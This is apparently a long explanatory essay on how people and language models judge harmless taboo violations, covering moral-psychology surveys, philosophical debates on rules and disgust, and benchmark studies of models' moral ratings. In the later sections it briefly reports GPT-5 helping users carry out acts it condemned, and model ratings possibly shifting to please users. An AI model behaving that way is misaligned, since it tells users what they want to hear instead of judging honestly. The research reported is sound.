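The villagers don't treat every rule this way. Many families have inherited a taboo against pork or chicken, and adults say that eating the meat is wrong only because it disobeys the ancestors who forbade it. Astuti told 15 adults about an abandoned baby whose adoptive family knew nothing of his origins, and 80% said that his birth parents' food taboo wouldn't affect him. The villagers thus distinguish rules that depend on somebody's authority from rules that don't, which supports Turiel against the idea that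 traditional societies have no concept of convention. However, they consider respect for ancestors a moral matter, so the food taboos don't fit neatly into his category of convention.

### Everyday norms in dozens of societies

All these comparisons assume that people in different places understand the question in the same way. In three studies published in 2015, Emma Buchtel and her colleagues collected examples of immoral behaviour from ordinary Chinese and Western people and asked others to judge the examples. Westerners tended to use the word "immoral" for acts they considered especially harmful, while Chinese participants were more likely to use the Chinese equivalent for uncivilized behaviour, such as spitting in the street.

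Buchtel's results suggest that language partly explains why people gave harmful examples when Schein and Gray asked them for a moral wrong. The results are good evidence that people can put a breach of civility in their main category of moral wrongs, as the norm-enforcement view predicts. They don't show that Chinese people mind harm less, because a speaker may keep one word for bad manners and stronger ones for murder.

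In 2021, Kimmo Eriksson and a large international team compared responses to norm violations among nearly 23,000 people in 57 countries. Some violations were selfish, and others were merely odd behaviour in a social setting. In every country, the less appropriate people found an act, the more appropriate they thought it was to confront the offender, avoid them or gossip about them. The link between breaking a norm and deserving a response therefore appears to be very general, and it doesn't require a serious injury. But in countries where people disapproved more of physical confrontation and ostracism, they were more accepting of gossip. Someone who says that nobody should stop or punish a man may therefore still expect the neighbours to gossip about him, yet would count as permissive on the 1993 question about punishment.

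In 2025, Eriksson's team reported on 150 everyday norms in 90 societies, using answers from about 25,000 people. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on purity were generally more permissive, above all about vulgar behaviour, but they were stricter about behaviour that had bad consequences for others. This fits Shweder's view that moral codes differ in emphasis, since a society can relax one kind of norm while tightening another. Compared with data from about twenty years earlier, norms were more permissive overall, but people were less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

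Vulgar acts did not become more acceptable along with the rest, as they should have if concern about harm were simply replacing concern about purity. People may now see vulgarity as inconsiderate, and so as a minor harm to whoever has to witness it, or they may object to it as degrading as much as they ever did. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because participants rated how appropriate each act was, not how much harm it did. A survey that also asked about expected harm, repeated every few years, could show whether people's views of the harm changed before their views of the act.

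## Is it a mistake to condemn a harmless act?

Anyone who says people overgeneralize when they condemn Julie and Mark is claiming that the rule against incest shouldn't apply to the siblings. Psychologists can find out where the condemnation comes from, but whether it is right is an ethical question.

People who argue about whether it is a mistake to condemn a harmless act often fail to separate whether the act is wrong, whether a rule against it is worth having, and whether the person who did it deserves blame. A driver who goes through a red light without looking deserves blame even if the road happens to be empty. A driver who is taking a sick child to hospital, and who looks carefully before going through, may well be doing the right thing, but the law about red lights is still worth having.

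The answers may also depend on how dangerous the act was. The story as told leaves some risk. In a safe version, both would be infertile, nobody could ever find out, and nothing about the night could upset them later or damage their relationship. They would also know all this, since otherwise they would still be doing something they believed was risky. No real brother and sister could be so certain, but an objection that disappears in the safe version was an objection to the danger.

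### Rule worship and over-inclusive rules

In 1956, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined that he had promised a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realizes that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken people's trust in promises. Smart thought he should give the money to the hospital. He called it "rule worship" to keep a rule even when certain that breaking it would do more good.

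Smart thought people should still follow rules of thumb when they are short of time or biased in their own favour, as they often are. He also pointed out that blaming someone is itself an act with consequences, so there can be good reason to blame a person who did the right thing. A follower of Smart could speak out against incest at every opportunity and still believe that Julie and Mark, in the safe version, did nothing wrong.

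The legal theorist Frederick Schauer explained why a good rule usually covers some cases that its reason doesn't. A restaurant owner who wants to keep dogs from annoying the customers puts up a sign saying "No dogs". The rule is over-inclusive, because it also keeps out a well-trained dog that would sleep under the table. The owner could write "No annoying dogs" instead, but then the dogs' owners would decide which dogs are annoying, and most of them would judge their own dogs too favorably.

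Sunstein defended a flat ban on incest on similar grounds, and a small calculation shows when that defence works. Suppose 1,000 pairs of adult siblings are tempted, and that sex would damage 900 of the relationships and only benefit the other 100 pairs. A flat ban that everyone obeys prevents 900 harms and denies 100 pairs a benefit. If the ban instead exempts siblings who are sure they will be fine, and all 100 safe pairs and a third of the others are sure, then 400 pairs go ahead and 300 of them come to harm. The exception is an improvement only if each safe pair gains more than three times as much as each harmed pair loses. The numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on how many people would wrongly think themselves safe, and tempted people are poor judges of whether they are safe.

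This is an argument for having the ban, but it doesn't follow that each of the 100 safe pairs would do wrong by breaking it. Schauer accepted that an authority can have good reason to demand obedience from people who have good reason to disobey.

Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism closes this gap. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if the great majority of each new generation accepted it. Those consequences include the effort of teaching the code, so a code full of exceptions does badly. If the best code bans incest outright, Julie and Mark acted wrongly even in the safe version, because hardly anyone could check that its conditions held. The burden the ban places on people also affects which code is best. Siblings who grew up together seldom want to break the ban. Those who first meet as adults may want to more often,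 and they have no shared family life to damage, so the best code might make an exception for them.

Smart's complaint also applies to Hooker. If rules matter only because of their results, it seems odd to follow one when breaking it would do more good. Hooker replies that he doesn't start from a duty to produce as much good as possible. He defends his theory by arguing that it fits our most confident moral judgments better than its rivals do, and he adds that the best code would include a rule about preventing disasters.

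Some people whom interviewers called dumbfounded may have reasoned similarly. Royzman and colleagues suggest that a student who mentions inbreeding may be explaining why there is a rule against incest, and takes for granted that Julie and Mark broke it. If so, telling the student about Julie's birth control pills is like telling the restaurant owner that one particular dog is asleep.

### Feelings that outlive the danger

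Hooker's defence uses confident moral judgments as evidence. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that many of them shouldn't count as evidence. He recalls that in 1907 Hastings Rashdall thought he could refute the view that only pleasure and pain matter by arguing that it couldn't explain the value of sexual purity. Few philosophers would make that argument today. Singer thinks a moral theory should tell us what to do, and that it doesn't need to fit our intuitions or explain how we came by them.

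Singer mentions Julie and Mark as evidence that intuitions drive moral judgment, but he makes his own argument with runaway trolleys. Most people would throw a switch so that a trolley kills one person instead of five, yet they wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five. Singer argues that our ancestors could kill only at close range, so people evolved a strong reaction to pushing and none to switches. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Critics reply that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is also an intuition. Singer answers that this intuition doesn't seem to be a product of our evolutionary past.

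In 2014, Greene used an argument of this kind against condemning incest. He described Joe and Jane, siblings who were separated in childhood, met as adults, fell in love, and took precautions against having children with genetic diseases. Greene argued that we ought not to condemn them if our inclination to do so comes from an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects, birth defects aren't an issue in their case, and we have no other reason to condemn them.

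Greene's 2017 paper compares such a feeling to the habit of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing even when it is full and no longer wants the food. Greene imagines three philosophers among these rats. One presses out of duty, and another believes that a rat of good character must press. The third notices that pressing helps nobody and stops, though it feels a little uneasy. The dutiful rat is a caricature of Kant. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene had argued that moral philosophy built on duties and rights is largely a rationalization of feelings.

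Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that the argument about Joe and Jane doesn't need the science. If there is a good reason to condemn all incest, for example that it erodes an important boundary within families, that reason holds wherever the feeling came from. If there is no such reason, we should stop condemning Joe and Jane, and we can know that without a theory of evolution. Greene had expected an objection like this. He said that the clause about having no other reason only stops people from falling back on other justifications, so that they have to consider their feeling alongside the explanation of it.

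Lott is right that the origin of a feeling can't show that Joe and Jane did nothing wrong. But he doesn't count the feeling as evidence, and many people who condemn incest have little other evidence. Someone who hears a smoke alarm has reason to suspect a fire. They lose that reason when they learn that steam from the shower set it off, although the house may still be on fire. Similarly, someone whose only reason for condemning Joe and Jane is that the act feels wrong can lose that reason because of Greene's argument.

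Greene's argument can do this only because it is narrow, applying only where the danger behind the feeling has gone. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* sets out the much broader argument that believing we should care for our children, return favours or avoid incest would have helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not these beliefs were true. If that discredits the belief about incest, it also discredits the belief about children.

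The danger may still be present in the case of the siblings Julie and Mark. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) draws on research that treats feelings as the output of a flexible learning system rather than fixed reflexes. People may therefore sense a danger before they can name it. Greene largely agrees about this story. Contraception deals with the genetic danger, but he thinks people may also have learned over many generations that sex is bad for sibling relationships. That lesson still holds if Julie and Mark really are risking their relationship.

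The disagreement is about whether to trust moral intuitions in unusual cases. Greene compares them to the skills of someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean, who may manage in the Mediterranean but not on the ice in Manitoba. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that philosophers can't rely on an intuition just because a sophisticated process produced it, and must give reasons for trusting it. Nobody has experience of siblings who cannot hurt each other, so a feeling about such a case is poor evidence, whether it came from evolution, culture or a careful upbringing.

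### Reckless acts that turn out well

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson, whom Royzman and colleagues quote, called contraception a "red herring" because the real danger is that Julie and Mark will irreparably damage their relationship as siblings. On his view and Railton's, they are like a drunk driver who gets home safely. They were lucky, and someone who condemns them even after hearing that no harm followed is still applying the rule for the reason it exists, because the risk was there when they made their decision.

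How wrong this makes them depends on the size of the risk and who bears it. If they value their relationship a thousand times as much as one enjoyable night, even a 1 in 500 chance of losing it makes the night a bad bet. But they both agreed to it, and risking one's own happiness on a bad bet is usually foolish rather than wrong. The drunk driver endangers strangers who haven't agreed to the risk. The closest equivalent to those strangers in the story is the parents, who would suffer if they found out.

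Two members of a band who sleep together may also be risking something they both love, and most people would call that unwise at worst. A defender of Jacobson can answer that a sister, unlike a band, can't be replaced. That is a fair point and could justify judging the siblings more harshly, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference in how people react to the two cases.

### Wrongs without harm

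Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher of law, imagines a man who lets himself into your house while you are at work and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing, and you never find out. Most people would say he has wronged you. They would say the same of a landlord who watches a tenant through a hidden camera and never tells anyone, even if he could prove that the tenant had no chance of discovering it. Ripstein thinks such acts are wrong because the intruder uses what is yours without your permission. He offers this as an alternative to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets the state restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

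Joel Feinberg, who defended a version of Mill's principle in the 1980s, could resist examples like these through his definition of harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. He thought that nearly every wrong sets back some interest, if only the interest in running one's own life, so the man in your bed has harmed you. This keeps the connection between wrong and harm, but it has the problem that critics of Schein and Gray complain about, since you can now suffer a harm that makes no difference to anything you will ever experience. Feinberg allowed that some evils might give nobody a grievance, but he argued that they almost never justify criminal punishment.

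The nap and the camera are good evidence that an act can be wrong without hurting anyone. They give little reason to condemn Julie and Mark, who both agreed and who used nobody else's body, property or privacy. They give more reason to condemn Jennifer. The donor presumably didn't leave a body to a pathology lab for a research assistant to eat, so she took something without permission, and cooking it thoroughly doesn't change that. The son who neglects his mother's grave is in a similar position if, as Feinberg believed, some of a person's interests survive death. The family who ate their dog are closer to Julie and Mark, because they owned the dog.

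Anyone who argues that the safe version is wrong therefore needs an objection that consent doesn't answer. Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023), in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, find one in the story's first sentence, which says that the two are brother and sister. For many readers this is the most important moral fact in the story, yet Haidt has asked about two consenting adults "who happen to be siblings", as though it were an accidental detail.

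Kronqvist and Elgabsi draw on the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, who thought that people differ morally in the words they use to describe a situation as well as in what they choose to do. "Making love" and "having sex" already express different judgments of the same act, and so do "incest" and "consensual sex between adults". Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that a reader who can't decide which description matters most is confused because the concepts conflict, and that an interviewer who records only whether the act was "OK" will mistake this confusion for a lack of reasons.

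This objection applies equally to the safe version, since Julie and Mark are still brother and sister. But it can sound as if it just repeats the verdict, so its defenders need to explain why being siblings rules out sex. Perhaps part of having a brother is having someone who loves you without sexual interest. That explanation fits Julie and Mark better than Joe and Jane, who have the same parents but have not lived together since early childhood. If people condemned both couples equally, they would probably be objecting to something other than what siblings are to each other.

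### Whether repugnance carries wisdom

Leon Kass, who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued in 1997 that repugnance sometimes expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He was writing against human cloning, but he also mentioned incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, and eating human flesh. He doubted that anyone could give an argument equal to the horror these acts arouse, but he didn't think this made the horror less justified. Kass conceded that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. He gave no general method for telling which revulsions are wise.

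Martha Nussbaum objects that people have felt disgust towards Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes, and have used it to justify persecuting them. She traces disgust to our discomfort at having animal bodies that leak and decay. Indignation, by contrast, responds to the thought that someone has been wronged, so another person can challenge it by showing that nobody was.

The record is a strong reason not to treat disgust as sufficient grounds for a law. It is weaker evidence that disgust never detects anything, since indignant mobs have also done a great deal of harm, and that doesn't show that indignation never detects anything. A better test may be whether people still feel disgust after getting to know those it is aimed at. Greene reports Railton's suggestion that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage because they felt connected to relatives, friends and co-workers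 who, not long before, would have stayed closeted. Hardly anyone can apply this test to incest, because the harmless cases stay hidden.

Haidt defends some repugnance on practical grounds. In a 2013 interview he said that societies should try to overcome disgust at homosexuality, because about 5% of people are gay and a ban would spoil many lives. Very few people need sex with animals to live a full life, so he was willing to accept the shared revulsion at it for the sake of having some morals in common. This is a reason to keep a norm, but not to believe that the few who break it are doing anything wrong.

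### The act, the rule and the blame

| Ground for objecting | Is the act wrong as told? | Is it wrong in the safe version? | Does it support a general rule against incest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of the single act (Smart) | Yes, if the risk outweighs the pleasure | No | Yes, as a rule of thumb |
| The best code of rules (Hooker) | Yes, if the code bans incest | Yes, unless the code makes an exception | Yes, if the exceptions would cost more than they gain |
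| Recklessness (Jacobson, Railton) | Yes, or at least foolish | No | Yes, because most siblings would be taking the same risk |
| Use without permission (Ripstein) | No | No | Only where someone hasn't consented |
| What siblings are to each other (Kronqvist and Elgabsi) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less clearly for siblings raised apart |
| Repugnance (Kass) | Probably | Only if the feeling responds to something besides danger | Yes, according to Kass; Nussbaum would not base a law on it |

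Someone who condemns the safe version as reckless has made a mistake by their own standard. Someone who accepts Hooker's theory can condemn it without making that mistake, because on that theory a rule can apply to a case even when the reason for the rule does not. Whether the person has overgeneralized therefore depends on what they think rules are for, as well as on what the rule against incest was for.

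Julie and Mark can be blameworthy even if their act could not have caused harm. If they don't know that the night is safe in the safe version, they are still willing to risk each other's happiness, and that willingness is as blameworthy as it is in the original story. If they do know, anyone who blames them must find some other fault, such as indifference to what a brother or sister ought to be.

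Neighbours who heard about the night couldn't tell whether it was the safe version, the ordinary one, or a case in which one sibling had pressured the other. They could reasonably suspect the worst, and if they were wrong, their mistake would be about the facts. A reader who has accepted every stipulation in the safe version can't appeal to such suspicions.

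## How language models rate harmless violations compared with people

A model that learns from people who condemn Julie and Mark should learn to condemn them too, whether or not that is a mistake. The Allen Institute for AI put an early test of this idea, a program called Delphi, online in October 2021. Delphi took a description of an act and returned a label (good, bad or discretionary) with a short phrase such as "It's ok". Its developers trained it on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations, without giving it any general principles, and hoped it would extend those judgments sensibly to new cases. The judgments apparently came mostly from young, educated Americans working online.

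Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave the language model Delphi several questionnaires that psychologists use with people. Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy among Shweder's three moral codes, and more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Liberal, educated Americans answer in much the same way, and the students in Haidt's 1993 study had mostly tolerated the family that ate its dog. Fraser and colleagues therefore expected Delphi to rate Haidt's five harmless stories as acceptable, but it rated all five as wrong.

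Delphi also called 11 of 16 breaches of convention wrong, including a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. It labelled none of the 16 discretionary. On a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), 330 people had rated such acts 0.2 on average. The lowest rating above zero is 1, so at most a fifth of their ratings expressed any disapproval.

Delphi's verdicts on Haidt's stories are less surprising than Fraser and colleagues thought. When interviewers asked only whether an act was at all wrong, even the Philadelphia students often said yes. Delphi's "bad" is closer to that answer than to a judgment that the act is wrong in every country. The salad is better evidence that Delphi had overgeneralized, because hardly anyone objects to it. But a single label covered both rude and immoral acts, so a worker who marked loud chewing as bad may not have thought it immoral,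 and Delphi could not distinguish rude acts from immoral ones.

Other critics objected to the whole project. Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued that averaging people's moral judgments doesn't make the result correct. On abortion, for example, an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" and a later one "It's acceptable", but neither answer represents a country divided on the question.

### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

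The salad comes from a set of vignettes that Scott Clifford and three colleagues published in 2015. Many studies of language models have since used the set. Sixteen vignettes describe breaches of convention, and 116 describe moral violations, each chosen to represent one of the five original moral foundations or liberty, which was added later. The purity violations, which the researchers call sanctity violations, include a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner and a morgue employee who eats his pizza off a dead body. The table gives the American ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, as *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them.

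| Kind of violation | Average wrongness | Judged it morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 2.81 | 88.8% |
| Fairness | 2.80 | 96.5% |
| Care | 2.79 | 93.8% |
| Liberty | 2.57 | 91.6% |
| Authority | 2.34 | 89.9% |
| Loyalty | 1.99 | 82.1% |

People rated purity violations the most wrong on average, even though about one in nine didn't think they were wrong, so those who did condemn them must have done so strongly.

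In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (November 2025), Kirgis gave the vignettes to 21 models from six companies. Each prompt contained one vignette and asked for a rating on the same scale. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers. For the rest, he could see the probability of each rating and used those probabilities to calculate a weighted average.

The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of purity, authority and loyalty less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. Most models rated breaches of convention at about zero. Only the models from xAI and Meta rated them at least as severely as people did.

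Most of these models therefore didn't make Delphi's mistake about ketchup. A model that applied rules about harm to harmless acts should also rate purity violations more severely than people do, but on average these models rated them less severely. Their ratings resemble those of a person who cares a lot about harm and not much about degradation. Yan and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing toxic and biased answers, which would teach a model much more about care and fairness than about purity. Kirgis thinks the later stages of training may be responsible but says his results can't establish this.

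The vignettes are a less exact test than Haidt's stories because they don't say that nobody was hurt. Each one also begins with "You see", so at least one person witnesses the act and may be upset by it. A model's low rating for the man with the chicken could mean that the model gives little weight to purity, or that people saw a harm in the scene that the model left out.

Kirgis also found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than smaller and earlier ones. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. He calls this drift possibly concerning, but his baseline is a single American sample from 2015. Eriksson's surveys suggest that everyday norms have become more permissive since the early 2000s, so some of the gap may be due to changes in Americans' views since 2015.

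Earlier research found the reverse. In *AI Psychometrics*, models emphasized purity, authority and loyalty more than politically moderate Americans did. Those models were older, and they answered a questionnaire about abstract principles instead of rating particular acts. The type of question matters, since Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* that the principles GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the questionnaire didn't match their ratings of vignettes describing particular acts.

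Yan and colleagues turned the 116 moral vignettes into 1,160 illustrated scenes, with the offender's words in a speech bubble. Models had to classify whether the act was wrong, identify the foundation it violated and choose what the character should say. GPT-5, the best of the 27 models, got 91% right for fairness and 83% for care but only 64% for purity, where guessing would score 38%. Models often labeled purity violations as acceptable, or as wrong because of harm or unfairness.

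The second kind of error resembles Schein and Gray's view that people see harm in acts researchers classify as purity violations. But a model can also learn this error from the way people argue. Anyone who publicly writes that an act is wrong has good reason to mention a victim, even if that isn't what bothered them, so a model trained on their writing will explain why acts are wrong in terms of harm.

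### Condemning the dog-eater and helping him cook

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* (2025) comes closer to the original experiments, because it used stories about taboo acts described as harmless. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. All three gave judgments similar to people's but slightly more lenient, with less condemnation of the acts and less support for stopping them. Their ratings of an act's wrongness followed their ratings of how bothersome it was, not how harmful.

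In 1993, Haidt and colleagues drew the same conclusion about people who condemned such acts, and the researchers infer that a model can pick up the structure of human moral intuition from language alone. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that if a model accepts that nobody was hurt, it will rate every story low for harm, and ratings that hardly vary can't predict its ratings of wrongness. The finding is still a problem for the perceived-harm view, which implies that a model's ratings of wrongness should rise and fall with its ratings of harm. It is much weaker evidence of anything like disgust, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of revolting behaviour will have learned that "bothersome" and "wrong" tend to go together.

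A model's training data may also include accounts of the experiment. Psychologists have discussed the dog story for more than thirty years, often reporting that feelings predict people's verdicts better than harm does. A story about an unfamiliar taboo would be a fairer test if nobody had published it before the models were trained.

In the second study, GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but frequently complied when a user directly asked for help carrying them out. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly stated a malicious purpose. The researchers describe GPT-5's compliance with requests for help with acts it condemned as a failure to turn moral judgment into moral restraint.

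People also sometimes help with acts they condemn. A butcher may be disgusted by what a customer plans to do with a chicken and still sell it, because it is the customer's business. To know whether GPT-5 is unusual, we would need to put people in the same position and count how many help. The two results together suggest that GPT-5's verdicts depended on whether an act was taboo, while its willingness to help depended more on whether someone meant harm. That would make sense if it learned the verdicts from human writing and the refusals from later training against harmful requests. On the norm-enforcement view, people who condemn an act also want to stop it, but GPT-5 often condemned acts without trying to stop them.

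### How a high correlation can hide a difference

Researchers often summarize the match between models' and people's ratings with a correlation. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's over 464 moral scenarios. Even with a correlation of 1, which would mean that the two sets of ratings fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, the model's ratings could differ from people's.

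Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, on 60 situations that 940 people had rated. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models rated bad acts worse than people did, and good and neutral acts better. One model used only 9 different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings had 57 different values.

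An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Five acts are rated from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good).

| Act | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a drowning stranger | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Taking the bus | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating the family's dead dog | −1.2 | −2.5 | 1.3 |
| Hitting a child | −3.2 | −4.0 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and people's is 0.98 because the acts fall in the same order, with similar spacing, in both sets of ratings. But the model's rating doesn't match people's for any act, and its rating for the dog is twice as harsh as theirs.

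A high overall correlation between a model's ratings and people's can hide a large disagreement about harmless violations. Suppose people rate 25 good acts at 3, 25 serious crimes at −3 and 10 harmless violations at −1. A model gives the same ratings to the good acts and the crimes but rates all 10 harmless violations at −3. The correlation is still 0.97, almost entirely because the model distinguishes good acts from serious crimes, which any competent model can do. To find out whether a model overgeneralizes, researchers have to look at the harmless violations separately and compare the ratings themselves.

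### Changing a word so that the harm disappears

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 of Dillion's scenarios to give it a quite different meaning. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate either version from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The instructions warned that some of the wording would seem bizarre but was not an error. Several of the changes removed the victim or most of the harm. The table gives the rating for the original act and then for the changed one.

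| Original act and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking a crying baby until it is brain-damaged; shaking a baby doll until its battery dies | −3.49, then −1.62 | −4.00, then −3.46 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour; on an elderly mosquito | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |
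| Lashing a pony with a whip; with a blade of grass | −1.96, then −1.10 | −3.58, then −3.56 |
| Eating pizza off a dead body; removing pizza from a dead body | −2.82, then −0.44 | −4.00, then −2.52 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 for the new wording. When the wording changed, people's ratings shifted by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. Llama 3.1's ratings shifted by about 1.2 points, as did those of Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that researchers had trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

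One model condemned a man for lashing a pony with a blade of grass almost exactly as much as for using a whip. It also gave 3.86 to someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and 3.81 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted, while people's ratings fell from 2.60 to −1.35. It rated someone who shields their money from falling debris almost as highly as someone who shields their partner. An overextended rule against harm could explain the first result, but not the high ratings in the other two. Schröder and colleagues propose an explanation for all three, that the models respond more to how similar the words are to familiar sentences than to what the sentences mean.

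People's ratings were usually more spread out for the new versions than for the originals, and some readers may just have found the mosquito confusing. All four models are also based on systems from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones now exist. The method is worth repeating with current models and with harmless violations written for the purpose because, unlike the famous stories, it removes the harm from an act while keeping nearly all the words that normally go with it.

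### Predicting what people think of bad manners

Models predict very well what people think of ordinary behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus, to make 555 scenarios. About 40 Americans rated how appropriate each one was, from 0 to 9. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average ratings, then compared the models' errors with how far each of 555 participants' own ratings were from the averages.

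| Model | Average error, in points | Participants further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-5's estimates correlated slightly better with people's ratings than GPT-4.5's did, accounting for 91% of the variation compared with 89%, but they were further from the actual ratings. Grizzard found the same difference between correlation and accuracy.

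The comparison with individual people favors the models because participants gave their own opinions, while the models estimated the average rating. Suppose half the participants rate taking a selfie in church 0 and the other half rate it 9. The average is 4.5, so every participant is 4.5 points away from it, while a model that answers 4.5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for behavior people openly disagree about.

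In some cases, the models seem to have applied a general expectation about a behaviour and overlooked the setting that makes it harmless. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, while the models' estimates were between 1.0 and 1.9. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models missed an exception, because mumbling is generally bad manners but is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four models also badly underestimated how appropriate it is to read in church. They apparently treated it as a sign of inattention, while people probably thought of hymns and scripture. The fourth, GPT-5, rated it too high. The models also made mistakes in the permissive direction. All four, for example, rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did. Since the models made both kinds of mistake, the cause seems to be gaps in what they know about cinemas and churches more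 than a general tendency to forbid.

Estimating a norm accurately is also different from judging that it's wrong to break it. In Sripada and Stich's theory, one mechanism works out what the local rules are and another makes people want to enforce them. Strimling's results show that models are very good at the first task, at least for the United States. They don't show whether a model would itself call belching at an interview wrong, but the near-zero ratings that models gave breaches of convention in Kirgis's study suggest that most wouldn't.

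### Which people the models resemble

Whether a model is "slightly more lenient than people" depends on which people it is compared with. In Philadelphia in 1993, most of the poorer adults wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, but few of the students did. A model that favoured stepping in half the time would look permissive compared with the poorer adults and severe compared with the students. Comparing it with an average of the two groups would hide this difference.

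Models are less accurate about people outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models against ratings that Eriksson's team had collected in 90 societies. The models underestimated how much societies differ and got some of the differences wrong. For example, if the real average rating for an act is 2 in one country and 7 in another, a model might estimate 4 and 6.

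In "Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models", a paper that UMass Amherst (2026) announced in March, Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari asked whether models stereotype the moral values of different cultural groups. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, most of the text that models learn from comes from Western societies. On the purity view, a model's ratings reflect concern for purity only as far as its training text and raters do, so they should match the ratings of people in Western societies better than those of people elsewhere who care more about purity.

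GPT-4o's overall score also fell from 73% to 56%, and GPT-5's from 77% to 71%, when Yan and colleagues tested them on a Chinese version of their scenes. But the scenes still came from vignettes that Americans had written and rated. A lower score could mean that the model understood the Chinese less well or that it gave an answer Chinese raters would have preferred, and researchers would need ratings from Chinese people to tell which.

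A model's wrongness ratings can also depend on the identity the user states, as *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The norm-enforcement view allows for this, because each group has its own norms and a model may apply those of the user's group. But the ratings would also shift if the model were just giving users the answers they want.

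Models' moral judgements can change with differences in wording that shouldn't matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different moral answers when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found similar instability in newer models, including GPT-5.2. They presented Clifford's vignettes in pairs, asked which violation was morally worse, and checked whether the choices gave a consistent ranking of the foundations. They did this for five models at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 cases, swapping the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking or made a consistent one impossible.

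Purity varied in rank more than any other foundation, from the worst kind of violation to the least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models produced nearly the same sensible order, with physical harm first, purity second or third, and disloyalty last. For three of those four, the average order didn't match any of the rankings that had gone into it. The models answered without reasoning, and their rankings might be more consistent if they reasoned first. But a study that reports only a model's average rating for purity violations could describe a position that the model never takes.

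## Do language models extend rules past their reasons?

A model may condemn harmless rule-breaking because it has overextended a rule about harm or because it is repeating what people write, and researchers can't tell which from the verdict alone. They can learn more by removing the reason for a rule to see whether the verdict changes, by studying which harmless requests the model refuses, or by finding the parts of the model that produce its verdicts.

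### When people accept an exception

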